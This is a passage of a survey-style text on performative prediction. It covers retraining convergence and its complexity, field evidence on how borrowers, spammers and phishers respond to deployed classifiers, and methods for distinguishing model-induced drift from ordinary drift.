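Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A version with two features made it possible to plot the path of the models, which ended near the optimum when the response was weak and oscillated when it was strong.

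Only one of the values they tried, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. They also tested a method that takes a single small step towards the minimum in each round instead of retraining fully. It converged for small ε, although none of the values met the condition of its own theorem. The conditions were therefore stricter than necessary on these data.

The applicants in this simulation all move by the same amount, even those already certain to get a loan. This makes the response smooth, as the theorem requires, but the experiment can't show whether real applicants behave that way.

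Logistic regression also has a convex loss, but neural networks generally do not. A small change in a network's parameters can greatly change its output, while two networks with very different parameters may make the same predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure how sensitive the data are to changes in the model's predictions rather than its parameters. They need the loss to be strongly convex only in the prediction, a condition squared error meets for any network. But they assume more about the data, because they measure shifts with the χ² divergence, which compares two distributions point by point and is infinite if one contains cases that are impossible under the other.

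They tested this on credit data with a network that had six hidden units. Each simulated applicant replaced their manipulable features with those of a randomly chosen person with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk. For networks, the theory guarantees that retraining ends up near a stable model when δ is above about 0.67, and in the experiments the models behaved as expected at 0.7 and 0.9. But δ is the minimum probability of changing features. At δ = 0.7, even the safest applicant changes them 70% of the time, and the riskiest always does. The guarantee therefore covers powerful models, but only when their predictions have limited influence on the data.

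### Older data, slow responses and outside drift

Retraining only on the newest data discards what the engineer learned from earlier deployments. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that the factor εβ/γ is the best possible guarantee for such retraining. They then studied what an engineer could gain by combining old datasets.

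An invented example shows why mixing datasets might help. Suppose each retraining lands on the opposite side of the stable model and 10% further away, so the error goes from 1 to −1.1 to 1.21. If the engineer instead trains on an equal mixture of the last two datasets, errors on opposite sides partly cancel. The errors are then 1, −1.1, 0.06, 0.57, −0.35, −0.13 and 0.26, and they gradually shrink toward zero.

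Khorsandi and colleagues used the χ² measure of sensitivity to prove that averaging two datasets raises the limit on the convergence factor from 1 to about 1.155. In their credit simulation, averaging nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment in the early rounds. Longer histories helped more, but with diminishing returns, while memory and computing time kept growing. Under the assumptions of the original theorem, no way of combining datasets can guarantee a convergence factor below half of εβ/γ.

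Engineers also have to choose how often to deploy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish greedy deployment, in which every small update goes live immediately, from lazy deployment, in which the engineer first collects more data and improves the model offline. Lazy deployment needs fewer deployments but more data. It converges faster when the data respond strongly to the deployed model, while greedy deployment does well when the response is weak.

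So far the whole population has responded to each model before the next round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* allows for slower responses by using a transition map, which lets the new data depend on the old. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to converge in this setting, and it also covers populations in which some groups get information and resources sooner than others. In the coin example, suppose the coin moves only halfway towards its new bias in each round. Retraining still leads to 0.25, but each round leaves 0.6 of the remaining distance instead of 0.2. An engineer who watched for only two or three rounds could easily mistake the later movement for a change that the model didn't cause.

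In real data there usually is such a change as well. Lee and Zrnic, whose model mixes data that respond to the classifier with a share α<sub>t</sub> that does not, found that the unresponsive share makes convergence easier. The factor becomes

(1 − α<sub>t</sub>) εβ/γ

so if half the data never respond, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. The drawback is that the stable model itself moves when the unresponsive data drift. Lee and Zrnic add up the extra loss that retraining suffers compared with the stable model of each round. Their limit on this total grows with the distance that the stable model travels over time.

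The experiment used records of 30,000 credit-card customers and simulated how they responded to the model. When the group that did not respond changed at random in every round, retraining did best if that group's share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, retraining did best if everyone belonged to it. Exogenous data therefore stabilize retraining only if they are fairly stable, which is hard to count on during a recession or an epidemic.

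### Just past the threshold

When ε exceeds γ/β, retraining may fail, but another method might still find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

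The proof hides other hard problems inside the response. With a squared-error loss, retraining sets the model equal to the average of the data. If deploying θ produces data centred on g(θ), a stable model is a point where g(θ) = θ. Many hard problems amount to finding such a fixed point for some function T. Anagnostides and colleagues choose

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

which has the same fixed points as T. When λ is small, the sensitivity is barely above 1, the threshold for this loss. A harmless-looking response, only slightly too strong for the convergence theorem, can therefore conceal a very hard problem. This remains true even if the data shift in a straight line as the parameters change.

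Efficient methods can still find a rough answer slightly above the threshold, but the range in which they work narrows as the required precision increases. An engineer could try to get back below the threshold by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty may eliminate the meaningful solutions.

The result concerns the worst case among models with many parameters. A bank whose model uses a dozen features may easily find a stable one, and a one-parameter problem like the coin is easy. But even an engineer with plenty of computing power can't be sure of always finding a stable model in reasonable time, unless the whole class of problems turns out to be easier than researchers believe.

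### Do attackers respond smoothly?

Sensitivity is plausibly low when many people each adjust a little to a score. But spammers usually face a yes-or-no decision, and a small change in the model can change their best response a lot. In the earlier example, a slightly lower threshold made a sender give up the disguise.

Whether the data as a whole jump depends on how the senders' scores are spread. If they are spread evenly, a small change in the threshold affects only a few senders' decisions. If one campaign sends half of all harmful items from a single template, those items all change together, and no finite ε describes the response. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a kind of noise in which each sender is slightly wrong about the threshold. This would make the jump less abrupt, but a spammer with a test account can remove much of the noise. The χ² version of the theorem does not apply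 either, because disguised items gather just below the threshold and the place where they gather moves with it. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond to decisions rather than to predictions, and leave that case to future work.

The people who use a model can also cause such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

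Even a smooth response does not guarantee that retraining will settle down if the engineer trains the filter only to make the fewest errors, because an error count is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The threshold example, with harmless items between 0 and 4, harmful ones between 6 and 10 and disguises worth almost 3 points, can show what happens. Suppose disguised items land 0.1 below the threshold, and the engineer retrains on the latest data each round, choosing the middle value when several thresholds are equally good.

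Starting from 5, she sets the threshold at 4.45, then 4.18, then 4.04. The disguised items are now mixed in with the harmless ones, so as she lowers the threshold by 0.1 a round to catch them, she blocks slightly more harmless items each time. At about 3.54, so few senders can still disguise their items that catching them would mean blocking a larger number of harmless ones. The best threshold on the latest data is therefore 5.22, which blocks nothing harmless. When she deploys it, 53% of harmful items get through and the error jumps from 11% of all items to 26%. She then starts lowering the threshold again. If she had stopped retraining at any threshold between 3.1 and 4, the error would have stayed at 11%.

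Farina and Perdomo avoided both the jumps and the hardness result by not requiring a single stable model. Instead, the engineer chooses at random from the models she has trained so far. This mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They proved that the mixture is stable whenever the training method has "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond, and a version of it covers responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

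The forecast that alternated between 1 and 0 is an easy case. If the engineer trains on all the data so far instead of only the latest, the forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and approach ½. No single forecast is stable, but a mixture of them comes as close to stability as she likes. This supports the older suspicion that a spam filter trained on all its past mail would cycle less than one trained only on the latest round. For specific training methods, though, Farina and Perdomo's guarantees cover convex losses such as squared error, not a count of errors.

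A stable mixture can also perform poorly, because the comparison uses data that people produced in response to the mixture, and they might respond differently to a single new model. In the alternating example, the average loss happens to approach 0.25, the best that any one forecast could achieve. With the coin, training on all past data leads to the stable forecast of 75% heads. The engineer never deploys anything close to the better forecast of 83.3%, and so never discovers it.

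## How much do people and attackers respond in practice, and how fast?

The retraining experiments assumed a strength of response and calculated what would follow. Measuring how strongly real borrowers or spammers respond takes field studies. A convincing study needs a change of model at a known time, a record of the data under each model, and a way to rule out other causes. Researchers have done such studies with ordinary people who stood to earn money from a rule, but for spammers and phishers they mostly have only the dates of changes.

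### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through smartphone apps that decide how much to lend based on how the applicant uses the phone. A 2018 estimate found that 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with an app that imitates these lenders. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, and paid them each week according to a rule. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so the app predicted characteristics such as income and intelligence instead of creditworthiness. The average weekly payment was similar to a typical loan from such an app, but participants didn't have to repay it.

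In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could record each person's normal behaviour. In other weeks, they randomly assigned each person a behaviour and a price for it, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A holiday or a network failure would have affected people with different offers alike, so differences between them show a response to the rule rather than drift.

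People responded within the six days that each offer lasted. An extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while an extra cent per person called in working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. The individual estimates are imprecise (the standard error on the 25 texts is 16), but a test of all the incentivised behaviours together suggests that the responses were very unlikely to be due to chance. Some payments also changed behaviour they did not target. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. Responses were roughly proportional to the size of the incentive, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

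The researchers converted these responses into costs. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person

(c/2) d²

where c depends on the behaviour. Someone who earns β for each unit then gains βd − (c/2)d², which is greatest at d = β/c. A low c therefore means that the behaviour is easy to manipulate. The last column of the table applies this formula to a payment of one cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated c, in cents | Extra units per week at 1 cent each |
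|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of an evening call, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the costs of changing 64 behaviours. A person who sends 29 extra texts earns 29 cents and bears a cost of about 14 cents in money and trouble. The highest cost, for changing the share of time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre's office, is 184 billion cents, which must mean that the researchers saw practically no response. How easily people could manipulate a behaviour was a poor guide to how useful it was for prediction. For example, the phone's average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easiest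 to change.

People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Most of this variation was unexplained, since people who called themselves technically skilled had only a 9% advantage.

### Hidden rules and published rules

In the last stage, the app used one of two rules to offer up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that keeps only the most useful features, and was based on the assumption that people would behave as they did in the control weeks. The manipulation-aware rule used the estimated costs to predict accurately once people had responded to it, which makes it a Stackelberg solution like the ones in strategic classification.

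For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls. It subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent and gave no weight to texts received. It also subtracted 0.12 cents for each evening text, because evening texts were somewhat harder to manipulate.

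Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula, with a calculator that showed what they would earn. Across the targets, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 38% when they had to guess it. Under the income rule, people who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

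The next table gives the typical error across all targets. The error is the difference between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristic.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If the institution had switched to the manipulation-aware rule when it published, its error would have been only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. (An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), gave about 8%.) The $0.51 gap between the two published rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone the gap was $0.19, which could easily be chance.

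The model of behaviour ranked the rules correctly but greatly overestimated how much people would exploit the ordinary one. It forecast an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the manipulation-aware rule, it forecast $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. This fits Jagadeesan and colleagues' suspicion that models of perfect response exaggerate what people do.

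The experiment also suggests that secrecy works better, at least for a week, than theorists of strategic classification tend to assume. But participants who had to guess the formula had little chance to study it. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months working out an African lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A lender in that position would have seen nothing unusual for months, and anyone measuring the response during that time would have found almost none.

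Other features of the design limit how far the figures apply to lending. Phone use predicted income weakly to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation between people. The payment also rose smoothly with the score, while a loan applicant often faces a cutoff, so a small change in score can be worth a great deal or nothing.

To see what ordinary retraining might have done, the researchers simulated it with artificial people, using the costs measured from real ones. The retrained rule came close to the manipulation-aware one after about four rounds and then got worse. The loss was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

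Governments face similar behaviour when they decide who qualifies for aid. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. Presumably they wanted to look poorer, and hiding a television is much easier than selling it. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. The Indonesian experiment isolates a response, whereas the Colombian estimate relies on the timing of the disclosure.

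### What spammers did after each filter release

The release dates of a public spam filter are on record, and they can partly substitute for an experiment that assigns filters to spammers at random. SpamAssassin is a free filter whose rules anyone can read. Each rule checks for one trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to a message's score. The filter usually treats a message as spam when its score passes 5.

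In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of a spam filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had collected from 1998 to 2010. This let them test spam against filters released before it was sent as well as after. They switched off rules that depended on outside information, such as lists of blocked senders, because they could not reconstruct what those lists had contained in earlier years.

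Each release's new rules matched the most spam around the year of release and less afterwards. The only exception was the 2009 release, which was perhaps too new for spammers to have reacted to. The January 2007 release recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the most of the six releases, but under 30% of the spam from 2007. If spammers caused that drop, they adapted within a year. The filter's maintainers changed their rules at a similar pace, removing 315 of 591 rules and adding 187 between the releases of July 2003 and June 2004.

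Guerra and colleagues read this as evidence that spammers notice when a filter catches a trick and then give it up. The timing fits, but maintainers write a rule for a trick when they see a lot of it, and a trick at the height of its popularity is likely to become less common afterwards whether or not anyone writes a rule. In one of the study's own examples, spammers broke up words with invisible HTML code. The share of spam that did so had begun to fall by the end of 2003. SpamAssassin's rules against it came out in June 2004, so they cannot have started the decline, although other filters may have.

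Some tricks persist after filters start checking for them. In July 2003 SpamAssassin began to check for illegal characters in subject lines. The trick became slightly less common, then more common than before, and did not decline again until after 2008. Calton Pu and Steve Webb, who had earlier studied the same archive, called this pattern "co-existence" and the disappearance of a trick "extinction". In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman formally defined both patterns and looked for them in a separate collection of 169,274 messages from five years. A trick can survive a rule because one rule adds only some of the points needed to block a message, or because the mailboxes that matter to the spammer use a different filter.

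Some public rules last. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one that recognised a particular format in the markers separating the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. The author picked this rule to show that a very successful one could stay effective after publication, so it isn't evidence of how long a typical rule lasts. The example does suggest why some rules last longer than others. Mailing software writes these markers automatically, and a spammer who bought the software may not know they exist.

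Spammers also don't all adapt at the same time. In 2010 the newest of the six filter releases was the best match for about 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders still used old bulk-mail programs or still believed in old tricks. They also saw a rise in 2010 in spam that the 2007 release recognised best, and thought that spammers might have returned to tricks that the newer filter had stopped checking for. This would be a real-world example of the cycle in the simulated Ling-Spam contest, but one rise is weak evidence for it.

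In contrast, an earlier analysis by Terry Sullivan, summarised by Guerra and colleagues, concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. Sullivan compressed SpamAssassin's checks on 2,500 messages into two measures. One held 70% of the information and stayed constant over time, while the other held 16% and changed. The earlier and later findings are compatible if most of a spam message stays the same while a few features change to get it past the filter. Those few features can matter most for filtering.

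The longest of these studies, Wang, Irani and Pu's *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, covers 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. A longer record gives a better picture of how spam changed, but without the dates when filters were deployed, it cannot show how much of that change was a response to them. Spammers also had other reasons to change their mail, such as new products to sell.

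### Hours on a social network

Email archives show changes by month or year, but an attack inside a single platform can be over much sooner. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe the defences that Facebook ran in 2011, which checked 25 billion actions a day. They divide the contest between attackers and defenders into four phases. In the first, the attack runs unnoticed. In the second, the defenders have noticed it and are preparing a response, for example by training a model. In the third, the response works and the attacker has yet to find out. In the fourth, the attacker knows and is changing the attack. Attackers do their damage in the first two phases, so defenders try to shorten those and prolong the others.

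The paper plots one phishing attack hour by hour. A small set of accounts first sent friends a link to a fake login page. Some of them entered their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour and responded at once, and the volume fell as the owners got their accounts back.

Those eight hours are the defenders' reaction time. Stein and colleagues write that attackers can also respond quickly, but they give no figure. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) also write, in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, that evasion "tends to be rather quick", but give no measurement. This belief is widespread and probably correct for many attacks, but it rests mostly on the experience of people who run defences.

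When an attack spreads quickly, a classifier deployed sooner can be better than a more accurate one deployed later. Stein and colleagues would rather wrongly flag 2% of users today, while an attack affects 1,000 people, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They add that training data lose relevance while engineers refine the model, because the attack keeps changing.

They also give a sequence of moves and replies from earlier phishing on the site:

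1. Phishers sent the same predictable messages to hundreds of friends of each hijacked account, and simple text filters caught them.
2. The phishers inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images into the text, and spread the messages over different channels.
3. Facebook began to use reports from users, signs of unusual disguises, and the internet addresses from which the messages came.
4. The phishers moved to proxies and to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so that their messages came from addresses around the world.

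This account is better evidence that attackers respond than a falling curve in archived data, because each change they made defeated the feature that the defenders had just relied on. A phisher with no filter to evade has little reason to pay for a network of proxies. But the account is a company's description of its own successes. It gives no dates or counts, so we can't tell how many attackers made each change and how many gave up.

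### Cheap tricks

The attackers in these accounts used less exact methods than the attacker in theory, who finds the smallest or least costly change that crosses the decision boundary. Punctuation inside a word defeated the first naive Bayes filters, and phishers were still using it on Facebook years later. Thomas and Samosseiko's *The game goes on* lists other tricks from email: text that HTML or style code hides from a filter, and messages sent entirely as a picture, with random variations so that no two copies match. Sending a picture in effect removes the words from a text filter's view rather than disguising them, and a spammer can do it without knowing the filter's weights.

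Attackers also get other people to do the difficult part of an attack. Facebook used picture puzzles to tell humans from programs. Some versions of Koobface, a malicious program that spread through the site, showed the puzzle to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless somebody solved it. Many owners complied, so the program solved puzzles about as often as humans do. The attackers could not have achieved this as easily by altering an input. Similarly, a phisher who hijacks an account gains the trust of the victim's friends and doesn't have to imitate a trusted sender.

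Still, defenders write these accounts and can describe only the attacks they noticed, so an attacker who had computed a nearly perfect disguise would not appear in them. The man with 30 SIM cards came closer than most to the patient attacker assumed in theory, since he spent months experimenting before he acted. The evidence therefore supports planning mainly for low-effort tricks, but it cannot rule out careful optimisation.

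The difficulty of changing a feature explains much of the pattern, as it did in Kenya. Like Kantarcioglu and colleagues, Stein and colleagues recommended choosing features partly by how hard they are to change, and so preferred internet addresses to text. But attackers can invest in making a feature easier to change. After phishers paid for proxies, addresses became less useful too.

### Decay in malware detection

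Malware researchers commonly train a detector on programs from before some date and test it on later ones. This gives a more realistic estimate of the detector's performance in use than a random split does. It measures decay, the loss of accuracy as programs change, but does not distinguish between the reasons they change. Malware writers rebuild their programs to avoid detectors, but they also move to new operating systems and new kinds of theft, and legitimate software changes too.

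*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) distinguishes new classes of malware from slightly altered versions of known ones. An altered version may look more like a response to a detector, but its author may also have been fixing a bug. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from the year it was trained and 70% from the year after. If it never left the laboratory, nobody can have responded to it, so the whole fall has other causes, possibly including responses to commercial detectors that use similar features. If a company did deploy it, the fall could come mostly from responses to it or mostly from unrelated drift, and we couldn't tell which from the detection rates alone.

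Slow labelling makes it even harder to establish when attackers responded. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that where more than a million samples of web data arrive each day, analysts would need to work eight hours without a break to label 0.01% of them. Attackers may therefore have been using a new method for some time before it appears in the labelled data, and the date it appears can depend on the analysts' workload. Payment fraud is also labelled late when customers take weeks to notice and report a false charge. If recorded fraud rises after a detector is changed, some of the rise may come from charges made before the change.

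### The missing distribution map

Recording a real distribution map would require deploying a series of models and keeping the data that resulted from each one. In a 2026 survey of the field, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had done this. Researchers usually add an assumed response to a fixed dataset instead, as in the credit experiments on retraining. Others generate all the data from a formula.

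Kehrenberg and colleagues give several reasons why real data on how people respond to models are hard to collect. The data would cover only models that somebody deployed, and these probably don't include the best or the stable model. The data would also depend on what the models' parameters mean, so if a bank collected data under five linear models, a researcher could not look up how applicants would have responded to a neural network.

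Time is another obstacle. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. The bank must then wait again to see who repays. If each model needed two years, testing five in turn would take ten, and the economy would change in that time. The data would mix applicants' responses to the models with the effects of economic change, unless the bank ran different models at the same time on comparable groups of applicants.

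They add that such data could be unethical to collect, because learning how people respond to a bad model requires using it on them. A bank would have to refuse loans to people it expected to repay, or charge them more. A mail provider would have to let through phishing messages that it could have stopped. Publishing the results would also help spammers by showing which disguises worked against which filters.

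The Kenya experiment avoided some of these problems by paying volunteers and telling them about the data it would collect. It comes closest to a measured map from rules to behaviour. Once the researchers had estimated each person's normal behaviour and the costs of changing it, they could calculate the expected behaviour under any linear rule that used features whose costs they had estimated. But most of the map is calculated, and the forecast for the published ordinary rule shows how inaccurate the calculation can be. The app also gave different people different rules in the same week, so the data do not show what happens when a whole population faces one rule and people can copy each other's methods.

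Companies that run large filters are better placed to measure this response. Facebook's system could load new models while running and stored much of the data its classifiers processed, so by 2011 the company was already deploying one model after another and observing what happened next. Many mail providers, banks and platforms probably have similar records. They have good reasons not to release them, because the records contain private messages and payments and would show attackers which changes had worked.

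## How can a response to the model be told from ordinary drift and tested in advance?

As with the decay of malware detectors, a fall in a model's accuracy does not show whether people are responding to the model, people are changing for other reasons, or something has changed inside the company. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening drops when people listen less, but also when a software fault replaces activity counts with zeros. An engineer may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the software in the second.

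They tried a common way of estimating performance before labels arrive, which gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new data. Its estimate of the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, was off by 0.01 on average when listeners' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the software fault had caused the drop.

Retraining after an exogenous shift brings the model up to date until the world changes again. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that when people are responding to the model, engineers may have to keep reacting to drift that their own updates cause. Real data usually contain both kinds of shift, as in Lee and Zrnic's mixture model, so the practical question is often how much of the drift the model causes.

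Accuracy can also stay high when the data respond to the model, as with the bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted. Other measurements can help narrow down the cause. In simulations, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that different causes left different patterns in the data. For example, a change in how the label arises could lower accuracy while the features looked the same.

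### Three marks of an attack

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks that distinguish drift caused by attackers:

- Only the malicious items change.
- The change depends on which model the defender deployed.
- The change lowers that model's performance.

An engineer with labelled data can check the first and third marks. The second is harder to check because it concerns what attackers would have done under another model. The marks also fit attackers better than they fit other people who respond to a model. Honest loan applicants change their records too, and drivers who follow a traffic forecast don't want to make it wrong.

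Sethi and Kantardzic designed a detector for attackers who learn about a filter by sending it test items. Suppose legitimate items have the value 1 on two features and malicious items have 0 on both. If the filter uses both features, an attacker can discover this and set both to 1, making the malicious item identical to a legitimate one. If the filter uses only the first feature, an attacker can't learn from test items that the second matters. Changing only the first gets the item past the filter, but a hidden model that uses the second feature still classifies it as malicious.

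Their system ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two models. The first model makes the decisions that senders see, and the system uses the second only to track how often the two disagree. If disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, people label a batch of recent items. If those labels confirm that accuracy has fallen, the engineer retrains both models.

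The researchers tested this on four datasets with five simulated attacks in a row, each aimed at the current model. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole stream. The margin detector is an earlier method that raises an alarm when more items fall where the classifier is uncertain.

| Data | Never retrained | Every item labelled | Margin detector | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 94.8% | 54.9% | 90.5% |
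| Mouse movements of people and bots | 54.8% | 97.6% | 54.9% | 96.8% |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% | 95.7% | 62.4% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 93.5% |

The hidden-model system needed labels for only 5% of the items. The simulated attackers discarded any disguise they were unsure of, so few items fell in the uncertain region and the margin detector missed most of the attacks.

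Labelling the items the two models disagree on also helps when attacks are rare. In a test on the artificial data where 10% of items were malicious and people could label 5% of a batch, random selection produced a training set that was 8% malicious. Prioritizing disagreements raised the malicious share to 48%, and the F1 score rose from 0.65 to 0.86.

The simulation always drew legitimate items from an unchanging pool, so it never tested whether the detector could tell an attack from ordinary drift. A broken data field used by only one of the models could also make them disagree. The method relies on secrecy, but an attacker with similar data might work out which features the hidden model uses. Redistributing the features at each retraining, as in the table, gave slightly better accuracy than keeping the same split, but it exposes previously hidden features.

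### Switching the rule back and forth

To check the second mark, the engineer has to vary the model and see whether the data follow. CheckerBoard, a method from Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, does this on a fixed schedule:

1. Divide the range of a feature into regions and assign a class to each, in alternation. Classify incoming items by region alone, whatever a trained model would decide.
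2. After a set number of items, 1,000 by default, swap the classes. Keep swapping them at the same interval.
3. For each interval and each true class, compare the first 100 items with the last 100 to see whether items in the relevant regions became more or less common.
4. Put the changes that followed correct predictions in one group and those that followed incorrect predictions in another. Use a statistical test to check whether the groups differ.

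Suppose a mail provider alternates between blocking short messages and blocking long ones. If spammers respond to the filter, short spam should become rarer while short messages are blocked and more common while they are allowed. A seasonal trend toward short messages would be unlikely to reverse every time the rule changed.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 items with self-fulfilling loops, in which a particular prediction makes similar items more common. An extended version of the paper adds self-defeating loops, which are closer to evasion. Longer intervals made weak responses easier to detect because the responses had more time to build up. Sudden exogenous drift did little harm unless it occurred more often than the swaps. When there was no response, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, which is high for a test with a 1% significance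 level.

CheckerBoard was compared with two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN, applied to the features, detected the drift that a simple classifier caused and did better than CheckerBoard when the response was weak. But it can't distinguish such drift from drift that the model did not cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed the response every time because the feedback loops did not increase errors.

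On two real datasets, CheckerBoard found nearly all the simulated responses except the weakest. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of records belonged to the rarer class. This is a serious weakness for detecting attacks, which are often rare.

The method also requires deliberate mistakes, such as refusing loans to good borrowers on a schedule. Using the checkerboard for only some items reduces the harm but makes a response harder to detect. A random classifier could handle 75% of the items before detection became much worse. With a classifier that also influenced the data, detection was already worse at 25%. That classifier soon brought the data to a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect.

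### A small randomised test

An engineer can avoid the swapping by running two rules at the same time on comparable groups. Suppose an online marketplace scores every listing from 0 to 10 for signs of fraud and blocks those at or above a threshold. It randomly gives half its new sellers a threshold of 5 and the other half a threshold of 4. At the start, 10% of the listings in each group score between 4 and 5. After a month, the marketplace checks the latest listing each seller submitted and finds that the share is 16% in the group with the threshold of 5 and 9% in the other group.

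A holiday or a new product would have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that some sellers with the higher threshold learned to aim just below it. The marketplace has to count blocked listings as well as accepted ones. Otherwise the threshold of 4 would remove every listing between 4 and 5 from its group's count, and the groups would differ even if no seller had responded.

If both groups had risen to 16%, the cause could be ordinary drift or a response to something the two rules share, such as the words that raise a listing's score. To tell which, the marketplace would need another group whose model uses different features.

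Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for the smallest useful size of each group in this kind of comparison. If the two shares are a and b, it is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

for the usual 5% significance level. For shares of 16% and 9%, N is 172 sellers per group. This is a bare minimum, because at that size the test would miss the difference about half the time. To find it in four tests out of five, the marketplace would need about 350 sellers per group. If the shares were 10% and 9%, even the bare minimum would be about 6,600.

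Gower-Winter and Krempl developed the formula for a test of whether predictions affect outcomes, in which a coin toss decides each person's prediction. They explain that comparing people by the model's own predictions isn't enough, because borrowers whom a good model rates as risky will default more often whether or not the prediction has any effect.

They also applied the test to records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected men's clicks (p = 0.014), but there was no sign that it affected women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men was so small that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 of their records. A bank or hospital could rarely justify so many random decisions, so a small response may be impossible to detect in practice.

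Contact between the groups can also distort a comparison. A fraudster with accounts in both groups could move the best-disguised listings to the accounts with the higher threshold. The marketplace would then overestimate how much the group's behaviour had changed, and might expect a benefit from the lower threshold that would disappear once it applied to everyone. Putting accounts that share a bank account or device in the same group would reduce this problem.

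### What logged predictions can reveal

Companies have records of how people behaved under earlier models. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang worked out when such records are enough to estimate the effect of a prediction on an outcome. They assume that predictions change outcomes but not features. This assumption fits cases where a bank's interest rates affect repayment, but not cases where a spammer rewrites a message.

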